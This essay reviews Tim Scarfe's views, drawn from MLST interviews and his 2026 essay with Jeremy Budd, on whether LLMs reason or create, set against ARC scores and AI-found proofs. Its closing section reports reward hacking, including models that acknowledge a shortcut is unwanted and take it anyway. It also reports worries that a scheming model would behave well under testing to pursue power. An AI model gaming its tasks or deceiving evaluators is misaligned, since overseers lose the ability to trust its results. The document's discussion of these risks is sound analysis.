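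The episode's title raises the question of whether Duggar has "a high P(doom)?!", and according to the description his figure "might shock you". P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The notes don't include Duggar's number, and "high" means little without a time limit. A risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3% over ten years and about 26% over a hundred. The chapters include a "100-Year View" and a comparison of nuclear extinction with AI doom, so the discussion covered both the period and the cause.

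The number, whatever it was, is Duggar's. He and Scarfe share a programme and many doubts about LLMs, so a casual reader could easily attribute the alarming headline to Scarfe. Duggar thought that current LLMs had severe limits as reasoners and still attracted attention for his pessimism about AI, so a person can be sceptical of today's models without being optimistic about the future.

### "It's fair to say that yes"

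On 24 November 2024 MLST released an interview with Swarat Chaudhuri, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The interview contains an explicit concession about o1. The captions that Geometor (2024) published don't name the speakers, but the interviewer is presumably Scarfe.

Chaudhuri wanted to choose criteria, such as performance in mathematics, programming and planning, and measure models' progress on them rather than say that a model either reasons or doesn't. He considered how the machine gets its results a separate matter. Scarfe objected that a system could reproduce the trace of one piece of reasoning yet be unable to cope with a different situation. He said that language models generalise within the types of reasoning they have trained on, but that there are "holes in the Swiss cheese all over the place". Chaudhuri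 replied that Scarfe had named another criterion, robustness, and suggested adding the amount of computation too.

Scarfe then explained more fully what he thought was missing. He believed that reasoning lies on a "spectrum of strength". He thought language models seemed to build "very blown up circuits" without reusing them in different situations, while people apply a few compact, abstract patterns almost everywhere. This is the clearest statement of his position from the period, and he developed the idea of stronger and weaker reasoning in his 2026 essay.

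When they discussed o1, Chaudhuri called it a milestone with a lot of room for improvement. Scarfe agreed that it was "fair to say" o1 was reasoning when it met Chaudhuri's criteria. He then described situations where it might not be, such as when a problem is so hard that the model runs out of space, or when it hasn't trained on the domain. He also said that the way to get robustness was "building specific architectures to do specific things well", and that completely general blank-slate systems were not very robust.

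Scarfe accepted the word "reasoning" only for the cases that met his guest's definition, and he kept his objections about the machinery and the gaps. Still, his concession rules out the cruder view that LLMs only recite and never reason. He made it about four weeks before the o3 result, so that result can't have prompted it. The interview's chapters are all about reasoning and mathematics, and the concession doesn't address extinction.

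Chaudhuri's distinction between what a system does and how it does it is useful, but Scarfe had a good reason not to separate the two completely. Tests cover only a small share of the problems a system will be given, and someone who knows how it works can better guess how it will do on the rest. However, Scarfe's description of "blown up circuits" was an impression, and he offered no measurement of it in the exchange.

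### Harder puzzles, and then the scores rose again

MLST kept returning to the subject. The notes to its January 2025 interview with Chollet, which VoiceRank reproduces, begin with the heading "Is o1 reasoning?". Chollet already knew about o3's score during the recording but was not allowed to disclose it. He repeated his 2021 case for combining neural networks with exact, step-by-step processes.

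Two weeks later Scarfe interviewed Subbarao Kambhampati about whether o1 searches for its answers. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025) describes a "fractal intelligence" that works brilliantly at times and fails unpredictably at others, much like the Swiss cheese comparison. It also points out that users pay for o1's hidden steps without seeing them. Outsiders therefore have to judge o1's reasoning from its results.

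In March 2025 Chollet and his ARC Prize colleague Mike Knoop came on the programme to launch a second set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. At least two people had solved each puzzle, but according to Machine Learning Street Talk's *ARC Prize v2 Launch! (Francois Chollet and Mike Knoop)* (2025), the designers had picked puzzles that the leading reasoning models could not solve. The public version of o3 scored no more than 3%.

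Selecting puzzles that models fail, as was done here, helps find their weaknesses but is a poor way to estimate how weak they are overall, because the selection guarantees low scores. How long the weaknesses last is more informative. The first set of puzzles remained difficult for models for about five years. On the second, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 91.3% by October 2026, less than nineteen months after the set's launch, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the second set and 100% on a third, which ARC Prize had built in a different format.

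Chollet had said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. These results count heavily against the prediction that the gaps in the models' abilities would be permanent, but they don't establish that AGI has arrived, since somebody may yet write a fourth set of such tasks. A defender of Scarfe can fairly reply that he wasn't sure the limits were permanent, since he had asked Chaudhuri whether they could in principle be overcome.

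### Whether a probability of extinction can guide policy

In 2024, Scarfe asked Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, whether governments can base policy on estimates like P(doom). Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan had argued that they can't, because such estimates are personal judgments. Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from records of many past fires, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a good theory of orbits, but there is no comparable record or theory for extinction by AI. It is also impossible to check a forecaster's skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

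The force of this depends on how the number is used. Suppose a policy costs C, removes a fraction *r* of the risk, and the loss to be avoided is L. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the policy is worth having when

*p* × *r* × L > C.

If respectable estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 10%, the benefit on the left varies by a factor of a hundred. An expensive measure, such as a long halt to research, could look essential or foolish depending on which estimate a minister read. Kapoor and Narayanan are right to worry about that. A cheap measure, such as making companies report serious accidents, may be justified at both ends of the range, in which case nobody needs to agree on *p*.

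Their argument applies equally to a confident low estimate. Scarfe's questions to Kapoor are consistent with the doubts he expressed in 2023, but asking them doesn't show that he accepted Kapoor's answer.

### Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and Israetel

In November 2024 MLST released a discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for longer than almost anyone that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who created Mathematica. Wolfram is known for the idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that for many systems, even very simple ones, there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. A sceptic can use this against Yudkowsky's detailed predictions about a machine that has not been built, but it also counts against hopes of proving such a machine safe before switching it on. Scarfe's view that goals are an observer's fiction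 would put him nearer to the sceptic, though his decision to host the debate does not show that either guest had persuaded him.

The guests on the 2025 episode were Daniel Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon gets out of control. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a well-known public statement on extinction in 2023. Marcus was there as the sceptic about LLMs, but he had also asked the US Senate for much stricter oversight of AI. He can think that language models are a dead end and still fear what careless companies will do with them, or with whatever replaces them. If he is right about LLMs, society has more time to prepare and should use it.

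In December 2025, Scarfe himself debated Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist with a large following for his fitness videos. They argued about whether AI understands anything, whether superintelligence is coming, and whether it would kill everyone. A person can answer no to the first question and yes to the last, just as someone can deny that a chess program understands chess and still expect to lose to it.

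Doubts about whether machines understand affect the risk of extinction only if a machine needs understanding to do the dangerous things, such as adapting when its plans go wrong. Scarfe's point about Swiss cheese is more relevant here than any definition of understanding. A machine trying to take over against human resistance would face one unfamiliar problem after another, and a single bad gap in its abilities might stop it. The same gap would also be dangerous if people had already put the machine in charge of something important.

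## The 2026 essay on creativity and the evidence from working AI agents

A month after debating Israetel, Scarfe published the fullest account of his views on language models, an essay co-written with Jeremy Budd, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham who had joined MLST's Discord server. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) argue that current AI lacks creative power and will never be intelligent without it. They began from very different positions and spent about two years on the essay, so it may not match exactly what Scarfe would have written alone.

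### From reasoning to creativity

Budd and Scarfe see reasoning as a kind of process. A weak chess player who works through several moves and then picks a bad one has reasoned, while Magnus Carlsen may see the best move at once without reasoning. A calculator also follows a structured process, but it isn't intelligent by Chollet's definition, which is efficiency at acquiring skills, because it can't learn anything its makers didn't build in. Budd and Scarfe use the term "strong reasoning" for composing new models on the fly to handle novelty. They also fault Chollet for measuring only what a system can do, since a system might score well without understanding anything.

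Budd and Scarfe then discuss Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist whose book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* their title echoes. Stanley thinks that fixed objectives mislead people who want something ambitious, because the steps towards it seldom look like progress. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. He recommends looking for novelty instead. But novelty alone is easy to produce, since the static on an old television never repeats itself. Budd and Scarfe therefore add a condition from Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind and his colleagues, that an open-ended system must keep surprising an observer who nonetheless gets better at predicting its products by studying the earlier ones.

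A creative idea must also originate in the system that produces it, though the system need not have planned it. The engineer Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven after a radar set melted the chocolate bar in his pocket, and this counts as origination because he understood what had happened. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by luck would not have originated the play, because it could never do anything like it again. Outsiders can test a machine for origination by checking whether it succeeds repeatedly.

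### Picbreeder and the path to an idea

The essay's most original idea is phylogenetic understanding, a grasp of the path by which an idea was built. It comes from Picbreeder, a website Stanley launched in 2007. Visitors chose a picture they liked from several variants, the site bred new variants from it, and other visitors could continue from there. A small neural network drew each picture. One line of pictures led to a skull, though nobody was aiming for one. Somebody had picked a symmetrical ancestor, and the later networks kept the symmetry. Changing one parameter in the skull's network could open the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink.

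Stanley and his colleagues also trained the same kind of network directly to draw the skull. The picture was almost identical, but the network's internal representation was tangled. Budd and Scarfe conclude that work is derivative when its maker borrows ideas without understanding how they developed. Shallow understanding allows only recombination, which they call "quasi-creativity". Someone who understands a field can explore it, and someone who understands tools beyond their usual purpose can open up a new field. The three levels follow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who called them combinational, exploratory and transformational creativity.

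Much later in the essay, they admit that the comparison was not quite fair, because a network that has to draw only one picture can memorise it without learning about mouths in general. They also concede that image generators trained on more pictures than they can memorise learn interesting representations. The experiment therefore shows that two networks can produce the same output and differ internally, but it does not show which of them a language model resembles.

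A second difficulty is that one of the essay's headings is "Creativity needs phylogenetic understanding", but Budd and Scarfe later write that evolution produced the whole tree of life with no understanding at all. The easiest way to resolve this is to say that creativity needs a process that keeps what worked and builds on it, which a machine could do without understanding anything.

### Why they call the output of language models derivative

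A language model learns by predicting text that people have already written. A model that did this perfectly would reproduce its training data. Real models don't have room to store it all, so they compress it. Budd and Scarfe think the novelty in the models' output is an accident of this compression. They compare it to trying and failing to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory, which would technically produce a new book.

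They also cite the Creativity Index, which measures how easily someone could piece a text together from snippets of existing writing. Professional writers and historical figures scored better than models such as GPT-4, and training on human feedback lowered the models' scores. This is decent evidence about the prose of those models. The compression argument is weaker, because a process can produce abilities it does not select for. Natural selection, for example, favoured survival and reproduction but produced brains that can do number theory.

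Budd and Scarfe concede that GPT-4 beat people on three tests of divergent thinking, such as listing unusual uses for an object, and came close to them on practical puzzles like heating a pizza in a hotel room with an iron and foil. Simple rules about short runs of words matched 78% of one small model's predictions, but Budd and Scarfe decline to call the model a parrot on that basis, because the match doesn't explain how it picks the right rule. They also accept that models add something to their prompts, because image generators turn random characters into surprising pictures.

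Their treatment of reasoning models is harsher and has aged worse. They acknowledge the gold medals that OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but say the models failed the only problem that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought needed creativity. GPT-5 Pro improved a theorem in a published paper, but it used standard tricks that were already in the paper. A second version of the paper was already online, with a better result and a proof that Budd found more creative.

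The essay's best evidence is a study by Melanie Mitchell and colleagues using simple grid puzzles. Models solved up to 77.7% of them, compared with 73% for people, but the models' correct answers more often came with a stated rule that missed the intended idea than people's did. Budd and Scarfe concede that newer models might do better, and that reasoning models "technically synthesise new programs on-the-fly", though inefficiently and shallowly. That is very close to their own definition of strong reasoning, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how well the models do it.

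### Adding a checker

They are much more generous to systems in which a language model proposes answers and something outside it tests them, which Kambhampati calls LLM-Modulo. For example, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for Chollet's puzzles and looked for those that solved the worked examples. He scored 50% on the public version of the first set.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also feeds the best programs back to the models for improvement. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, when the record since 1969 had been 49. The saving grows with matrix size because the same method works on larger matrices divided into blocks. For 16-by-16 matrices, the counts are 48² = 2,304 and 49² = 2,401, a saving of about 4%. Budd and Scarfe concede that mathematicians have learned something profound from systems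 like this, but they credit much of the understanding to the checker.

In March 2026 Scarfe interviewed Robert Lange of Sakana AI about a related system, ShinkaEvolve, which keeps an archive of programs and uses language models to vary them. According to the unsigned description from Machine Learning Street Talk, they discussed whether such systems are parasitic on their starting conditions, and Lange replied that evolution doesn't need to extrapolate, only to recombine usefully.

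Lange's reply is strong because each useful recombination joins the archive and becomes material for the next. After enough rounds, the result can be very different from anything in the original collection, as the skull was. It still matters who chooses the problem. AlphaEvolve needs a person to choose it, and Lange's team wanted Shinka to invent problems too.

Budd and Scarfe give the most credit to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. Both sample many possible continuations of a game, guided by a neural network's estimates, and AlphaZero then trains the network on what the search found. AlphaZero trained without any human games, so it can't have been recombining human ideas. The essay calls AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol an authentic creative discovery that originated in the program.

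They limit this praise to exploration within a game, because neither program could carry its knowledge over to another one. There were gaps even within Go. Researchers led by Adam Gleave trained opponents that beat KataGo, a stronger program than AlphaGo, 97% of the time without playing well. Such tricks still worked 17.5% of the time after KataGo had practised against them. These limits are serious, but the essay's conclusion that current AI lacks the understanding needed for "genuine creativity" is hard to reconcile with the verdict on move 37.

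### Coding agents and the person at the keyboard

Budd and Scarfe attribute much of the excitement about coding agents to a "supervisor illusion", in which an expert writes a precise request, recognises bad output and asks again, then credits the model with the result. When a beginner uses the same tool, the quality falls. Budd and Scarfe concede that AI lets beginners make things they couldn't have made before.

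Scarfe interviewed Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, in March 2026. According to the transcript, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Scarfe estimated that he was "about 50 times more productive" with Anthropic's Claude Code when he worked alone on something he knew well. He doubted that this would carry over to organisations, where people have to share what they know. Howard replied that nobody was making 50 times more good software, and that his own team's study had found only a "tiny uptick" in what people shipped. Howard also compared coding agents to slot machines. Scarfe agreed, and described 14-hour sessions that left him needing days of rest.

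Claude had written a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Howard, the harsher critic, considered it a blend of existing compilers that even repeated one of their mistakes. Scarfe accepted this but stressed the tests, which showed the agents what still failed after each change. He had earlier said flatly that "AI is not creative", but he said language models "are creative" when they work with critics and verifiers.

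One of Howard's projects shows why the way a result is produced can matter. A complicated piece of software his company relied on kept crashing, and over a couple of weeks he used two OpenAI models to produce a version that worked. Nobody, including Howard, understood the new code, though somebody would have to work out what went wrong if it broke in a year. He didn't know whether to base a product on it.

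### Two proofs

The essay seems to have had a later version by June 2026. The abstract of *why creativity cannot be interpolated* that atomless (2026) posted on the website CreativeApplications.Net describes language models as coherent within any single frame but with "no trajectory of their own". It leaves open whether other systems could be creative. The most important mathematical evidence came later in the year. Mathematics is a cleaner test than software because a proof is either valid or it isn't.

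In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Mathematically, the conjecture is that if a polynomial in many two-valued variables has a low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and varies noticeably, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can read that variable first, then look for the next. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker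 Lean had verified the proof and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the problem. An operator is a rule that moves vectors around, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space with finite dimension of two or more, every linear operator has an invariant subspace besides the zero vector and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, also has such a subspace that is closed. Claude answered no by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers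 confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

These results count against several of the essay's claims. Budd and Scarfe had quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's remark that mathematicians had learned nothing profound from reasoning models, which is no longer true. They had also predicted that a derivative system would be lost when it had nothing similar to copy, but neither of these problems had a known solution for a model to copy.

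Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, so a defender could say that the methods were old. But under the essay's own theory, inspired work extends an existing line of ideas, so a debt to Enflo and Read would be no objection.

A better defence is Scarfe's remark to Howard that knowing how to check an answer is already partial knowledge of the problem. A proof checker does give a system a reliable test to use in its search, but it only establishes whether each step follows and offers little help in choosing the next one. If a proof had 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there would be 10^100 possible sequences to try. Most of the guidance on which steps to try has to come from somewhere else, and the model is the obvious candidate.

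The monkey test also counts against the essay. One hard proof might be luck, but two within about a month are hard to explain that way. It would help to know how many other problems the same systems failed to solve, since successes are much more likely to be announced.

How much of the essay's argument survives depends on how creativity is defined. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish a functionalist view, which looks at the observable qualities of the output, from an ontological one. The essay's denial of creativity is very hard to maintain on the functionalist view. A correct proof doesn't refute the essay's claims about tangled representations and the lack of a trajectory, because those claims are about process. People had also posed both problems, and success in mathematics doesn't guarantee good sense outside it.

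Claims about process still need a test, and the essay contains a promising one. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler says the deepest understanding of a position includes seeing why the winning line would fail in a similar one. Mathematicians could ask a model which assumptions its proof doesn't need, and where the proof fails without the others. If the model answered such questions reliably, the charge of shallowness would rest entirely on its internal workings.

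### Time horizons, cheating and the question of risk

Scarfe gives these doubts about creativity as his reason for not worrying about AI risk. He said so in an interview released in May 2026 with Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities and dangers of AI systems.

METR times people with relevant skills on tasks, mostly technical ones, that take from a few seconds to about 15 hours. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

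P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where P is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is 50%. In January 2026 AXRP gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. If *b* were 1, a value chosen here only to make the sums easy, that model would succeed at a third of tasks lasting 9 hours and 40 minutes. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 72 minutes. The summary of an earlier interview with Barnes, *The most important graph in AI right now*, reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months, from 15 minutes to an hour.

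Scarfe objected that a 50% success rate is nowhere near reliable enough to replace engineers. According to the edited transcript in The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Barnes replied that a model usually succeeds at a given task every time or never. The 50% is therefore closer to the share of tasks of that length the model can do than to its chance of succeeding at any one of them. She and Rein also cautioned that the people METR times are new to the task, so a job that takes an experienced employee 12 hours might take a contractor weeks.

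They also discussed reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In an old boat-racing game, an AI program that had no concept of a race earned more points by spinning in circles than by finishing the course. Newer models can explain in conversation that a shortcut isn't what the user wants, and then take it anyway when working on a task. Scheming, which is more sinister, means behaving well now to serve a long-term aim, such as gaining power. Barnes worried that a scheming model would look the same under testing as a well-behaved one.

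Scarfe said he wouldn't equate reward hacking with scheming. He suggested that a model that seems to scheme may just be following its prompt and drawing on science fiction. This fits his earlier argument that goals are an observer's fiction. He also asked whether calling something an agent is always a matter of interpretation. METR's practical answer was that what counts is what the system does when it has a real opportunity to achieve a long-term goal, though giving it that opportunity is also the most dangerous experiment to run.

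Towards the end Scarfe said he was "not worried because I don't think today's models are truly intelligent". Two months earlier he had told Howard that he had "updated a little bit" and that models "can be said to be intelligent in restricted domains". The two remarks are compatible if true intelligence means being able to acquire new abilities, as he told Barnes. He had also told Howard that intelligence without knowledge and constraints only takes a system "in the wrong direction faster".

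Howard worried most that people who relied on AI as it was at the time would stop becoming more competent. If AI turned out to be extremely powerful, he feared that alarm about runaway machines would lead society to give control of it to a few people, and that people who crave power would then seize it. He wanted it spread widely even in that case. Scarfe mentioned Hendrycks's point that attack may be easier than defence, which is the obvious difficulty with wide distribution, but they didn't pursue it.

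Scarfe's reason for calm has a gap, because AI research may be one of his restricted domains. Much of it involves making code run faster or models learn more efficiently, and a computer can score the results. Barnes described how progress on such tasks might let AI speed up its own development, and put the chance of this in 2026 at a low single-digit percentage. By Scarfe's account, a model with a good checker can be creative, so it might do a lot of this work without the broader understanding he thinks it lacks. He could reply that no checker can determine which research questions are worth asking, and Barnes acknowledged that METR knew much less about tasks that take a lot of effort to verify.
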